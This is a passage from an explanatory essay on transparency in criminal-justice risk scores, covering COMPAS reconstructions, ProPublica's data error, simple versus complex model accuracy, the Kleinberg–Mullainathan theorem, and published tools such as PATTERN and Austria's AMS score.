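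Mistakes should still be rarer on a short form. COMPAS collects 137 items, and if each had a 1% chance of being wrong, about three-quarters of questionnaires would contain at least one error, compared with about 9% of PSA reports. But *Official Response to Science Advances*, from equivant (formerly Northpointe), points out that most of the 137 items concern a person's needs and do not enter the risk score. The violent score uses at most 26 items, so at the same error rate, at most about 23% of violent scores would be based on at least one wrong item.

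Companies usually defend secrecy as their reward for developing an instrument. Rudin and colleagues reply that academics have always been willing to develop instruments at no cost to the courts. Academics still need funding for this work, and Arnold Ventures, which created the PSA, partly funded Rudin and colleagues' study.

### Recovering part of a secret formula

To show what secrecy costs, Rudin and colleagues tried to work out part of the COMPAS formula from public records in Broward County. Northpointe's manual for practitioners gives a formula for the raw violent score, which the company then converts to a scale of 1 to 10. In slightly tidier notation it is:

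raw score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

Each w is a weight that Northpointe keeps secret, and the last three terms are subscales that combine several answers from the questionnaire. Only the two age terms lower the score, so among people aged 30, the lowest score should belong to someone whose first arrest was the current one and who scores zero on every subscale. If the data include such a person at most ages, a researcher can plot everyone's raw score against age and read the effect of age from the lower edge of the points. Under the manual's formula, that edge must be a straight line.

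The edge is curved. For the violent score, it falls by 0.205 points a year up to about age 22, by 0.070 until the mid-thirties, by 0.040 until about 48 and by 0.026 after that, so a year of age counts about eight times as much at 20 as at 60. The edge for the general score, which covers any new offence, curves less sharply, falling by 0.056 points a year before 33 and by 0.021 after 50. The researchers estimated the curves from the scores of about 100 people with no known criminal history, after removing a handful whose ages looked wrong.

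They then subtracted the age part from each person's score and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race as an extra input. The table gives the typical error of four statistical methods, in raw score points.

| Method | General score, without race | General score, with race | Violent score, without race | Violent score, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.573 | 0.562 | 0.472 | 0.464 |
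| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 | 0.460 | 0.447 |
| Boosted trees | 0.521 | 0.506 | 0.452 | 0.443 |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 | 0.462 | 0.447 |

Including race reduced the error every time, but only by 2% to 3%. Rudin and colleagues infer that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once one accounts for age and criminal history.

However, a small gain in accuracy can hide a noticeable difference between group averages. If half the defendants were Black and half white, and race were unrelated to the other inputs, an average gap of about 0.22 points between the two groups would be enough to produce the drop from 0.573 to 0.562. On the reconstructed curve for the general score, four years of age makes the same difference for someone in their twenties. A gap between the groups could come from questions about work, schooling or drug use, which the researchers could not see, so it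 would not mean that race itself is an input.

### ProPublica's regression on race

Besides the unequal error rates, ProPublica had published a regression that estimated how each recorded fact changed a defendant's odds of a medium or high score. The odds were about 60% higher for Black defendants than for white defendants of the same sex and age band (under 25, 25 to 45, or over 45) who had the same number of prior offences, class of charge and record of later reoffending.

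The regression treated everyone in an age band as the same age. But on the reconstructed curve, a 26-year-old scores about 0.78 points higher than a 44-year-old in the same band with an identical record. The median age at scoring was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants, so the Black defendants in the middle band were probably younger on average. COMPAS would score them higher because they were younger, and a regression without exact ages would attribute some of that difference to race.

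Rudin and colleagues repeated ProPublica's regression on their own version of the data and also found a large effect for race, so ProPublica had not miscalculated. But for every model of the scores that used race, they could find another without it that was almost as accurate. A regression in which race matters therefore neither proves nor rules out that the formula uses race or a proxy for it. The regression also included whether the person went on to reoffend, which nobody could have known when COMPAS produced the score.

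equivant's *Response to ProPublica* had already listed misspecified regression models among the reporters' errors. Without the formula, outsiders had no way to compare ProPublica's model with the real one.

The reconstruction has the same weakness. The researchers had none of the 12 answers behind the vocation and education subscale and none of the 10 behind the substance abuse subscale. They expected both subscales to be closely correlated with race, but they write that only the designers of COMPAS could confirm their hypotheses. They were also surprised that criminal history explained so little once they had removed the effect of age. One person with 22 arrests and 40 charges had the lowest possible violent score. According to the manual, only age can offset a long record, so this should be impossible unless someone entered the record wrongly or left it out, and outsiders can't tell which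 happened.

Other researchers explained the same score differently. Megan Stevenson and Christopher Slobogin attributed roughly 60% of the violent score to age, according to the Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the “black box”* (2018). Rudin and colleagues object that this analysis assumed straight-line effects and lacked most of the questionnaire data. For instance, if young people tend to give answers about work that indicate higher risk, a model without those answers would count their effect as part of the effect of age.

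*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), a philosophical paper, describes a second model that copies the results of an opaque one as giving a "how-possibly" explanation, because it shows one way the original might work. The paper is discussing post-hoc explanations of machine learning, but the term fits the COMPAS reconstruction just as well.

### A rule with only one input

Rudin and colleagues next applied ProPublica's test of error rates to the simplest useful formula they could find, which labels anyone aged 24 or younger high risk and everyone else low risk. In Broward County, this rule's false positive rate was about ten percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, and its false negative rate was about ten points higher for white defendants.

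The source of the gap is easy to find because the rule has no hidden weights and no questionnaire. Its false positive rate is the share of people without a new arrest who are 24 or younger. That share was larger among Black defendants because the Black defendants in the data were younger.

The dispute therefore becomes whether a court may use age at all. Critics of the gap have to argue that counting youth is unfair, or that a gap this size is unacceptable even when its cause is legitimate, while the rule's defenders have to explain why a 19-year-old should face detention for being 19. A possible compromise is to compare error rates only among people of the same age, but the authors concede that any policy aimed at the young would still fall more heavily on Black defendants. Dropping both age and criminal history would leave few, if any, useful predictors of reoffending.

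Rudin and colleagues go too far when they use this to dismiss the error rates ProPublica reported. They reason that because the reporters controlled for age and criminal history in their regression, they must have thought a score based only on those two factors would be fair, and so could not also complain about error rates calculated without controlling for either. But a critic can consistently hold both that a score should not depend on race and that a gap in wrongful detention needs a justification, whatever its cause.

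The age rule also produces only about half of the gap that ProPublica found in COMPAS. The paper cites earlier work in which a simple rule based on age and prior offences was as unequal as COMPAS. If that finding holds, the rest of the dispute is about criminal records and how police decide whom to arrest.

### The exchange with Northpointe, Chouldechova and Garrett

In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) answered six invited commentaries, including one by Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza for Northpointe. Jackson and Mendoza called the formula in the manual "clearly informal" and said that the transformation of variables was beyond the scope of a practitioner's guide, which comes close to admitting that the score is not linear in age. Rudin, Wang and Coker replied that the manual prints an equation, and that practitioners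 and reporters could easily read it the same way they had.

Northpointe added that every agency using its instruments already has full access to the variables, logic and scoring processes. Defendants can have less access. In Wisconsin, according to Rudin and colleagues, the report sent to the sentencing court includes a warning that the method is proprietary, and it does not explain to defendants how their scores were calculated.

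One of the company's criticisms improved the study. The researchers had counted charges, but COMPAS counts arrests, and a single arrest can lead to several charges. When they recalculated with arrests, the general score's link to criminal history became somewhat clearer, so the weak link they first found may partly reflect the wrong input. The error counts against their reconstruction, but it supports the argument that a published formula makes fairness easier to debate, because a full formula would have specified arrests.

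Jackson and Mendoza also accused Rudin and colleagues of confusing, among other things, the complexity of a method with the complexity of a model. Some of the simple rules in this field come from elaborate computer searches. Rudin and colleagues answered that a critic needs to understand only the resulting rule. Their example, which they do not recommend using, predicts arrest for men aged 19 or 20, for anyone aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. A reader can object at once that it predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a 19-year-old woman with none. They report that by the time of the exchange, Northpointe was trying to make its own model public under a patent.

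In her commentary, *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, Chouldechova agrees that transparency is important but doubts that a simple public formula is enough. Scores only inform decisions. Risk is one of several considerations, and no equation combines it with the others, so a reader of the risk formula sees only part of what determined the outcome.

Rudin and colleagues accept this and see it as another reason to use readable scores, because a judge who knows which factors a score includes can also consider those it omits. They also propose working out the harms and benefits of each decision, including future crime, damage to families and violations of fairness, though they admit that even listing the harms would be a major challenge.

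Evidence from judges supports her objection. The survey of Virginia judges in *Judging Risk* found that their attitudes to risk assessment at sentencing varied widely. One judge reported paying very little attention to the worksheets and added, "I also don't go to psychics." Green, in *The False Promise of Risk Assessments*, argues that scores create many new points at which officials use discretion.

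Chouldechova's other main objection is that if a developer builds a score from unrepresentative cases, the resulting bias may be as hard to detect in a simple model as in an opaque one. For example, a table that gives two points for a previous arrest would look the same whether the data came from a county where police patrol every district equally or from one where they concentrate on a single neighbourhood.

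Rudin and colleagues reply that in many real cases, bias is much easier to detect in an interpretable model. They doubt that ProPublica would have investigated COMPAS if everyone had known it was a simple function of age and criminal history. That is a good point about hidden inputs, but Chouldechova was talking about unrepresentative data, and she seems to be right about that. The PSA's data, for example, are missing detained defendants.

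She also cited research in which very simple statistics revealed obvious unfairness in a health insurance algorithm and in commercial face-classification software. The authors respond that readable models have other advantages, such as exposing typing errors and helping judges, but this does not answer her point about detecting unfairness. She also suggested that simplicity might make a model somewhat less fair. They reply that a developer can often search among equally accurate models for one that is both simple and fair.

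In *Loomis*, a 2016 case, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS scores at sentencing, stressing that the scores were only advisory and that judges could discount them. Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke University, found this ironic because the formula is secret, so a judge understands the calculation no better than the defence does.

Suppose Dana has just joined a drug treatment programme, which the PSA does not count. Her judge can see that two of her seven new-arrest points come from her age and three from the pending charge, and can consider how far treatment should offset them. A judge with a COMPAS score can't do this, because the score doesn't show how much each factor contributed. Rudin and colleagues write that this judge can either ignore the score and rely on unaided discretion, or follow it and treat an advisory number as the decision. They regard unaided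 judges as black boxes too, so removing COMPAS without a transparent replacement would not satisfy them.

Garrett supported the authors but limited the scope of their findings. In the excerpt printed in the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Justice in Forensic Algorithms*, he notes that many common risk instruments are not secret or particularly complex. Results for one heavily criticised instrument in one Florida county do not necessarily apply to them.

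### Open data and an open formula

ProPublica's work contained another error, unrelated to the formula. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, plotted the people in ProPublica's two-year file by the date they were scored. ProPublica had collected criminal records up to the end of March 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 had a full two years of follow-up. The file correctly left out people scored after that date who had no new arrest, but it kept 998 who did.

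This raised the overall rate of new arrests from 36.2% to 45.1%. It also affected the figures at the centre of the COMPAS dispute.

| | Black defendants, original | Black defendants, corrected | White defendants, original | White defendants, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |
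| Higher-risk labels that were right (PPV) | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

The false positive rates did not change, because they depend only on people without a new arrest. The false negative rates barely changed, because the extra people had much the same scores as the other defendants with new arrests. ProPublica's main charge therefore still holds. Northpointe's defence is slightly weaker, because the gap in predictive value grows from four points to six and about half of the higher-risk labels given to white defendants are wrong.

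An open formula and open data expose different mistakes. Barenstein found 998 people in one of ProPublica's files who should not have been there. Because ProPublica had released its files, he could do this with a chart of dates and no knowledge of how COMPAS weighs anything. Northpointe had released nothing comparable about its model, and the problem with age took a chain of assumptions to uncover and remains unconfirmed. Publishing the formula would have settled how age enters the score, but it would not have revealed the mistake in ProPublica's file.

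Openness also does not ensure that anyone checks the data. Northpointe and Flores et al. both used ProPublica's files to attack its conclusions, and both missed the error. Northpointe did find a smaller error in another analysis. ProPublica conceded in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that 4 of 10,985 defendants had overlapping time intervals, which did not affect the result. Rudin et al. rebuilt the data from scratch because ProPublica had published its raw data and its analysis, but not the code that prepared the data for analysis. Barenstein writes that they may have avoided the error that way, but they did not report it.

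Operators can also publish the parts of a tool that are easy to disclose and withhold the data. In *Open Risk Assessment*, Garrett and Stevenson (2020) examined the tool that US federal prisons adopted under the First Step Act, a 2018 reform law. They found that outsiders could not verify several key choices, or that the government had not adequately justified them, including the validation data and the thresholds between risk levels. A prisoner can know every question on such a form and still be unable to dispute why a given total counts as high.

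### Easier for whom, and about what

Publishing a formula helps some people debate an instrument's fairness more than others. According to Northpointe, agencies that buy COMPAS can already see how it works, and statisticians debated its error rates for years without the formula. Someone like Dana's lawyer, who has one client's record, no dataset and no statistician, gains the most from publication, but she gains much less if the formula is long. If COMPAS's formula had nonlinear age effects and dozens of questionnaire items, she could recalculate a score with a spreadsheet, but she might need an expert to explain why a 20-year-old and a 23-year-old score so differently.

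A published formula also helps regular users understand updates. With a point table, a probation officer can compare the old and new versions line by line. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) deals with "update opacity", the difficulty of knowing how a new version of a model differs from the last. It argues that interpretable systems could remove this problem but warns that they may also be less accurate, which researchers still dispute.

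A published formula helps most in debates about inputs, weights and arithmetic, but it also helps in debates about outdated assumptions. Rudin and colleagues note that the relationship between age and crime has changed dramatically in many parts of the United States, so a score that still assumes the old pattern could be wrong about a whole generation. Anyone could compare a published age curve with recent arrests, whereas only the company can directly make that comparison if the curve is secret.

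A published formula is less useful for debating the reasons behind it. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) rejects the idea that a system is fair once it passes a chosen statistical test, and quotes earlier work that requires an evaluation to cover the reasons for a decision, its components and the weight of each. A point table like the PSA's leaves out the reasons. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) asks policy-makers to publish which definition of fairness they chose and what they gave up for it. People could then debate that choice, and an operator could publish this information even for a model too complex to read.

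Some lawyers doubt that accountability needs transparency. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2022) argues that discrimination law already provides a model for handling unfair algorithms, whether or not anyone can see how they work. This is plausible where the law lets a claimant start from unequal results and makes the operator justify them. But someone must have those results, and the approach does little for a person who is complaining about a wrong calculation rather than discrimination.

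Source code can reveal problems that an outcome test can miss. Garrett and Rudin describe a case in which a federal judge ordered New York City's medical examiner to disclose the source code of its software for analysing mixed DNA samples. The disclosure revealed a series of concerns about accuracy, and the city later stopped using the software. There is often no later event, such as a new arrest, to check the analysis of a disputed crime-scene sample against, so the code may be the best evidence a defendant can get. Risk scores are easier to check from outside because people can eventually compare the predictions with what happened.

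*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), which approaches the question from public administration, argues that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for people to accept an agency's authority. It holds that secrecy combined with few procedural safeguards leads to resistance, cascading errors and loss of trust. Its remedies include notice, public consultation, human consideration and redress for adverse decisions. On that view, an agency that publishes its formula but offers no hearing still lacks most of what a fair procedure requires.

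Debate about a formula can also take the place of debate about its purpose. Green considers risk assessment an ill-advised tool for challenging the central place of incarceration in criminal justice. Dana's lawyer could use the table to dispute the weight of a pending charge, but she would not need it to argue that nobody accused of shoplifting should wait for trial in jail, whatever their score.

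## Whether simple models cost accuracy or fairness

If readable formulas predict worse than opaque ones, a court that insists on them will jail more people who would not have reoffended, release more who will reoffend, or both. Rudin and colleagues' case for transparency assumes that any loss of accuracy is negligible. Studies of reoffending mostly support this assumption for models that a person can read, but less so for models that a person can calculate by hand.

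### Accuracy in predicting reoffending

Most of these studies measure accuracy by the AUC, or area under the curve. The AUC is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen person who reoffended a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1.

Zeng, Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction*, compared nine methods on the records of 33,796 people who left prison in 15 US states in 1994. The nine included their own, SLIM, which searches for the best point table with at most eight lines and small whole-number weights. They built each model on two-thirds of the records and tested it on the rest.

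| New arrest within three years for | SLIM point table | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Any offence | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Drugs | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| General violence | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Domestic violence | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Sexual violence | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Fatal violence | 0.62 | 0.70 |

The point tables are nearly as accurate as the best method except on fatal violence, where a parole board would least want to lose accuracy. Only 0.7% of the prisoners were arrested again for fatal violence, or about 80 people in the test data, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Complexity did not guarantee accuracy on fatal violence either. Random forests, which average the results of many decision trees, did no better than a coin toss, and neither did the standard methods for building a single tree.

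A model can match the best method and still make many mistakes. SLIM's table for any offence has five lines. It adds two points for release at ages 18 to 24, two for five or more earlier arrests and one for an earlier misdemeanour arrest. It subtracts one for having no earlier arrests and one for being 40 or older. It predicts a new arrest for anyone with more than one point. This rule identified 77% of the people whom police arrested again, but also wrongly flagged 45% of the others.

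Dressel and Farid (2018) found in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* that a simple formula using only age and number of previous convictions was nearly equivalent to COMPAS. They also asked 400 people online to predict reoffending from short descriptions of defendants. According to *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, 62% of these predictions were right, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

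COMPAS's owner, equivant, objected that the risk score has only six inputs, and that Dressel and Farid had probably built and tested their formula on the same data. The second objection is weak because a formula with two inputs has little room to fit the quirks of one dataset. The first matters more. If equivant is right, the study compared two short formulas and provides little evidence about complex models. It still suggests that the secret COMPAS formula is no more accurate than a simple one with two inputs.

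*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) tested more recent methods on about 250,000 cases from Kentucky and 1,954 from Broward County. XGBoost combines many decision trees, much as Rotterdam's model did. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) gives most inputs a separate curve and adds up the results, so a reader can see on a chart what each input contributes. RiskSLIM produces short point tables. The figures below are AUCs for predicting reoffending within two years.

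| Model | Any offence, Kentucky | Any offence, Broward | Violence, Kentucky | Violence, Broward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.759 | 0.655 | 0.784 | 0.676 |
| EBM | 0.751 | 0.664 | 0.777 | 0.673 |
| RiskSLIM | 0.708 | 0.624 | 0.744 | 0.655 |
| PSA | 0.711 | 0.605 | 0.743 | 0.649 |
| COMPAS | – | 0.631 | – | – |

Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretable models involve no practical loss of accuracy. That is fair for the EBM, but its dozens of charts would be hard for anyone to work through by hand before a hearing. In Kentucky, XGBoost would rank about 76 of every 100 pairs correctly and the RiskSLIM table about 71. These results varied by less than one pair in 100 between test samples, so chance does not explain the gap.

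The Kentucky table loses accuracy because it uses only the number of prior arrests. It gives one point for at least two prior arrests, another for at least three and another for at least five, and converts the total into a 12%, 27%, 50% or 73% chance of reoffending. A 19-year-old and a 60-year-old with two prior arrests each get the same score.

In *Accuracy, Fairness, and Interpretability of Machine Learning Criminal Recidivism Models*, Ingram, Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022) compared models using records of 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia between 2013 and 2015. Even the best readable model, a weighted sum of up to 62 inputs, was less accurate than XGBoost, an opaque model. It had an AUC of 0.77 and was right 71% of the time, compared with 0.81 and 74% for XGBoost. The inputs included the share of days a person had worked while on parole, which a parole board could not know before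 release, so the gap might be different for a model that a board could use.

All these comparisons concern crime and date from 2022 or earlier. A lender or welfare office has different records on each person, so it could not assume that a short formula would sacrifice as little accuracy or fairness.

### Moving a model to another place

Using a model somewhere other than where it was built can reduce accuracy as much as simplifying it. Wang and colleagues also built models on data from one place and tested them on data from the other, using only the inputs that both datasets shared. These are the AUCs for predicting any offence within two years.

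| Model | Tested in Kentucky, built there | Tested in Kentucky, built in Broward | Tested in Broward, built there | Tested in Broward, built in Kentucky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.757 | 0.689 | 0.659 | 0.617 |
| EBM | 0.750 | 0.704 | 0.663 | 0.612 |
| RiskSLIM | 0.704 | 0.649 | 0.622 | 0.568 |

A point table built in Kentucky ranked Kentucky defendants better than an XGBoost model imported from Florida. One reason is visible in the point tables, where the one for Broward County, Florida, counts being 31 or younger and Kentucky's does not use age. Part of the imported model's weaker performance may come from the data, because the Kentucky figures count only charges that led to a conviction, while the Broward figures count any charge.

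An instrument developed elsewhere can still work, though. The PSA, a national tool, did about as well in Kentucky as the local RiskSLIM table. A challenger who finds that a county imported its instrument has good reason to ask for local test results, but has not yet shown that the scores are poor.

### How a simple rule hides qualified people

A short formula leaves out most of what distinguishes one person from another. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, proved that under certain conditions leaving this information out reduces fairness as well as accuracy.

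In their model, every applicant belongs to an advantaged group A or a disadvantaged group D and has a true value to the decision-maker, such as a chance of repaying a loan. The decision-maker ranks the applicants and accepts them from the top down. Efficiency is the average value of the people accepted, and equity is the share of them who come from group D. A simple rule uses only some of the facts about applicants. It puts people who match on those facts in the same category and scores them all at the category's average value.

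According to the theorem, every such rule has an alternative that is at least as efficient and as equitable, no matter how many people the decision-maker accepts. For some numbers of acceptances, the alternative is strictly better on both counts.

Suppose 2,000 people apply to a lender that has money for 110 loans.

| Applicants | Chance of repaying | Group A | Group D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job, good rent record | 90% | 600 | 200 |
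| Steady job, poor rent record | 60% | 200 | 100 |
| No steady job, good rent record | 58% | 100 | 200 |
| No steady job, poor rent record | 30% | 100 | 500 |

The lender asks only about jobs. The 1,100 people with steady jobs have an average repayment chance of 82%, and the lender chooses among them at random. On average, borrowers repay 90 of the 110 loans and 30 of the loans go to group D.

The job category hides 200 members of group D who have a 90% chance of repaying. If the lender puts them first, all 110 loans go to group D and borrowers repay 99 of them. With enough money for 600 loans, the new rule also raises the number repaid from 491 to 500 and the number going to group D from 164 to 244.

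The proof depends on several assumptions:

- Group membership makes no difference to a person's value once all the facts are known. In the table, each row has one repayment chance for both groups.
- Group D becomes scarcer with every step up in value. Here there are three members of A for each member of D in the top row, two in the next, then one for every two, and one for every five at the bottom.
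- The rule scores each category at its true average.
- No two averages are equal by coincidence.

The second condition requires more than a lower average for group D. Kleinberg and Mullainathan construct a case in which group D has a slightly lower average, 0.174 against 0.182, but more members at the very top. In that case, one simple rule cannot be made both more accurate and fairer.

The theorem also allows the better rule to use group membership, and the example depends on this. Suppose the lender considers jobs and rent records but ignores group. The 800 people with both advantages now come first, and borrowers repay 99 loans, but only 27 or 28 loans go to group D, fewer than under the job rule. Good rent records are rarer in group D, so counting them helps the lender and slightly hurts the group.

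US lending law generally forbids lenders from using race or sex in this way. Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that the disadvantage may instead be something a decision-maker can lawfully consider, such as where a person grew up. They also argue that lawmakers need to know the drawbacks of banning the use of group membership.

Their other main result is that simplifying the rule gives the lender a financial reason to discriminate. A lender that has the full facts and is interested only in repayment gains nothing from knowing an applicant's group. Under the job rule, knowing the group helps the lender predict repayment, because applicants with steady jobs repay 82.5% of the time in group A and 80% in group D.

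Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave open whether their results extend to weighted sums in general, but a more general version of the theorem covers any categories that ignore group membership, as long as the rule scores each category at its average. The six PSA scores are such categories if a county treats each score as the rearrest rate of the people who get it, and the rate rises with the score. The theorem would then apply to the PSA, with release in place of a loan, if the other assumptions held. That is a lot to assume, since courts have records of arrests and not of each person's true risk.

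The theorem also does not show how much better the alternative would be. Some steps of the proof move only a tiny fraction of people, and a court might never notice such a small improvement.

### The reply from equally accurate models

To address the worry that simplicity harms fairness, Rudin and colleagues told Chouldechova they would look for a model that is both simple and fair among the many that fit the same data about equally well. These models are often called the Rashomon set.

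Zeng and colleagues' results suggest that many models perform about equally well. On arrests for any offence, eight of their nine methods had AUCs within 0.01 of each other. The models can still disagree about individuals. Suppose a man was first locked up at 20 and leaves prison at 22, with two earlier arrests, both for drug felonies. SLIM's table gives him two points and predicts a new arrest. Another five-line formula in the same study, with a similar false positive rate, gives him 0.15, which is below its threshold of 0.31, and predicts no new arrest.

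This reply is compatible with the theorem. The theorem holds for every simple rule that meets its conditions, including the fairest one a developer can find, but it doesn't imply that every complex model beats every simple one. A carefully chosen point table may well be fairer than the opaque model a court would otherwise buy. The reply is strongest where simple models match complex ones, as they nearly did for most outcomes in the 1994 data, and weaker in Kentucky, where the hand-worked table was clearly less accurate.

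Wang and colleagues' results by race show what that loss can mean. These are AUCs for any offence within two years in Kentucky.

| Model | Black defendants | White defendants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSA | 0.692 | 0.713 | 0.021 |
| RiskSLIM | 0.705 | 0.708 | 0.003 |
| EBM | 0.742 | 0.751 | 0.009 |

RiskSLIM had the smallest gap between the two groups, but the EBM was more accurate for both, including Black defendants. For violent offences, RiskSLIM was roughly calibrated across groups defined by race or sex, while the EBM was not.

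In Georgia, simpler models were not consistently fairer or less fair. Ingram and colleagues averaged six measures of disparity for each model. A decision tree had the smallest average disparity between men and women, but it was the least accurate model and, with 64 endpoints, too large to print. The readable weighted sum tied with a random forest and a support vector machine, an opaque method, for the smallest average racial disparity.

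### Proposing a less discriminatory alternative

Because many equally accurate models exist, a challenger can propose a less discriminatory alternative instead of only objecting to a gap. Such an alternative is a rule that serves the operator's purpose about as well but treats the groups less unequally. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment in the United States, an employer can defend a test with unequal results by showing that the job requires it. A claimant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. Title VII doesn't cover bail or lending, but a challenger can make the same argument to a county or a bank.

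The lender in the example has such an alternative, which is to ask only about rent records instead of jobs. Borrowers would then repay about 89 loans instead of 90, and group D would receive 40 loans instead of 30. Both rules ask one question, and neither uses group membership. The lender would have to explain why one extra repaid loan justifies giving group D ten fewer loans.

To search for an alternative, someone must first decide how much accuracy the operator can reasonably give up and which gap to reduce. They then build many models with different inputs, weights and cut-offs, discard those that are too inaccurate, and compare the gaps in the rest. A search can include many models, since Zeng and colleagues built 1,026 for their comparison. SLIM also lets a developer set limits in advance, such as a maximum false positive rate.

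The amount of accuracy loss considered acceptable can decide the dispute. In Kentucky, an operator could accept an EBM at 0.751 as equivalent to XGBoost at 0.759 and reject a point table at 0.708, while a challenger could argue that being able to check a score by hand justifies the point table's lower accuracy. The choice of fairness gap also matters, because when base rates differ between groups, closing one gap can open another.

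A search through hundreds of models will also find some that look fair by luck, so the challenger has to test the model it selects on people whose records were not used in the search. This takes a lot of data. Wang and colleagues did not assess fairness in Broward County because dividing 1,954 people by race or sex and then by score or outcome left groups too small for reliable results. A challenger in a small county would face the same problem.

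Developers can also try to score well on a fairness measure without making their model fairer. The Georgia data came from a contest run by the National Institute of Justice, a US government research agency, which offered prizes for accuracy and fairness. Ingram and colleagues report that one winning team admitted to having "gamed" the fairness measure.

A fairer model may exist even if a search fails to find one. The difficulty of finding the best SLIM table can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and Zeng and colleagues limited each of their main searches to four hours. Wang and colleagues add that most techniques for making a model fairer transform its inputs or predictions in ways that are hard to interpret, so fewer techniques are available for finding a model that is both fair and readable.

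The search depends more on data than on the formula. A challenger needs past cases with inputs, outcomes and group labels, as well as the existing scores for comparison. Dressel and Farid built a rival to COMPAS from public records without seeing its formula. But a challenger's rule must be fairer as well as equally accurate, and a rule based on age and prior offences can be as unequal as COMPAS.

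A challenger who has the formula can propose a specific amendment instead of a whole new model. Dana's lawyer could suggest that a pending charge should add one point to the new-arrest total instead of three. She could work out by hand that Dana's total would fall from seven to five and her score from 5 to 4. But she would need the county's records of past cases, not just the point table, to find out whether the amended version would predict arrests as accurately as the original, or whether it would narrow the gap between Black and white defendants.

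## What happened when scoring formulas were published

Dana's lawyer can draft an amendment to the PSA's points, but it changes nothing unless someone with authority over the formula adopts it. Public authorities have published all or part of the formulas for several other instruments, and critics of those instruments have had very different results.

### Pennsylvania's hearings and the federal prison tool

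In 2010 Pennsylvania's legislature told the state's sentencing commission to build a risk instrument for judges. The commission published development reports that listed the factors it was considering and the points for each. Early versions counted the county and the number of previous arrests. Critics could object to both, since Philadelphia has a far larger Black population than most of the state and arrests partly reflect where police patrol. The commission dropped the county and later counted convictions instead of arrests.

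The commission also held public hearings before adopting the instrument. In 2018 most speakers opposed it, including public defenders and civil liberties groups. Many argued that any score built on criminal records would carry past discrimination into new sentences. The commission postponed its vote and narrowed the instrument. The version it adopted in 2019 flags cases where the court should consider getting more information about the defendant before sentencing.

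Publishing the formula helped critics attack the use of county as a factor, because they could see that it added points to the score. The hearings probably did more to narrow the tool, because they gave critics a forum before any judge had relied on it. Those who rejected all scoring from criminal records could object without seeing the formula, as long as they knew the score used those records.

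The US Justice Department published the factors and point values in its prison tool, PATTERN, in July 2019 and invited public comment. PATTERN sorts federal prisoners into four risk levels, and generally only those in the lowest two can use credits from prison programmes to leave early. Civil rights groups objected that several factors would disadvantage Black prisoners. In January 2020 the department removed two factors: the person's age at first arrest or conviction, and whether they had surrendered voluntarily to serve the sentence.

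The annual review required by the First Step Act, published in December 2021, reported errors in PATTERN's scoring that the public comments had not uncovered. The US broadcaster NPR reported the following month that about 14,000 prisoners had been in the wrong risk category. The reviewers also found that PATTERN overpredicted general reoffending for many Black, Hispanic and Asian people and underpredicted violent reoffending for some minority groups. The Justice Department corrected the scoring in a new version, but the next annual review again found racial differences in prediction.

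A prisoner could check his own total against the point table, but the racial differences were discovered because Congress had required a review by people who had the follow-up records.

### Austria's employment score and Amsterdam's Smart Check

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, planned to score jobseekers on their chances of finding work and sort them into three groups. People with middling chances would get the most support, and those with poor chances would go to a separate, cheaper programme. In 2018 the model's developers published a paper with sample coefficients, the weights in a formula that predicts the odds of finding work. The weights were −0.14 for being a woman, −0.70 for being 50 or older, and −0.15 for caring for someone, which applied only to women. In a formula of this kind, these weights lower the odds by about 13% for a woman, about 25% for a woman with caring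 duties, and half for anyone 50 or older.

The coefficients caused a public row. Critics objected that the state would lower women's scores because they were women. Johannes Kopf, who ran the AMS, replied that the model measured existing disadvantages in the labour market and did not create them. Both sides could accept the numbers and still disagree about whether an agency may use them to ration help. Allhutter and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* that the model had many variants and that the developers had disclosed coefficients for only a small part of it. Jobseekers scored by an undisclosed variant could not work out their own scores.

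In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority prohibited the planned nationwide use of the AMS score from January 2021, mainly because it found no adequate legal basis for the profiling. A federal administrative court overturned the ban in December 2020. Three years later the Supreme Administrative Court set that judgment aside and sent the case back, because the lower court had not properly examined how far the score would determine counsellors' decisions. The published weights made the score notorious, but these legal questions did not depend on them, and the authority could have prohibited a secret formula on the same grounds.

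Amsterdam designed Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that deserved a closer look, and tried to make it fair from the start. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a readable type of model that did well in Wang and colleagues' Kentucky tests, and gave it 15 inputs. It left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. A joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* (2025) describes what followed.

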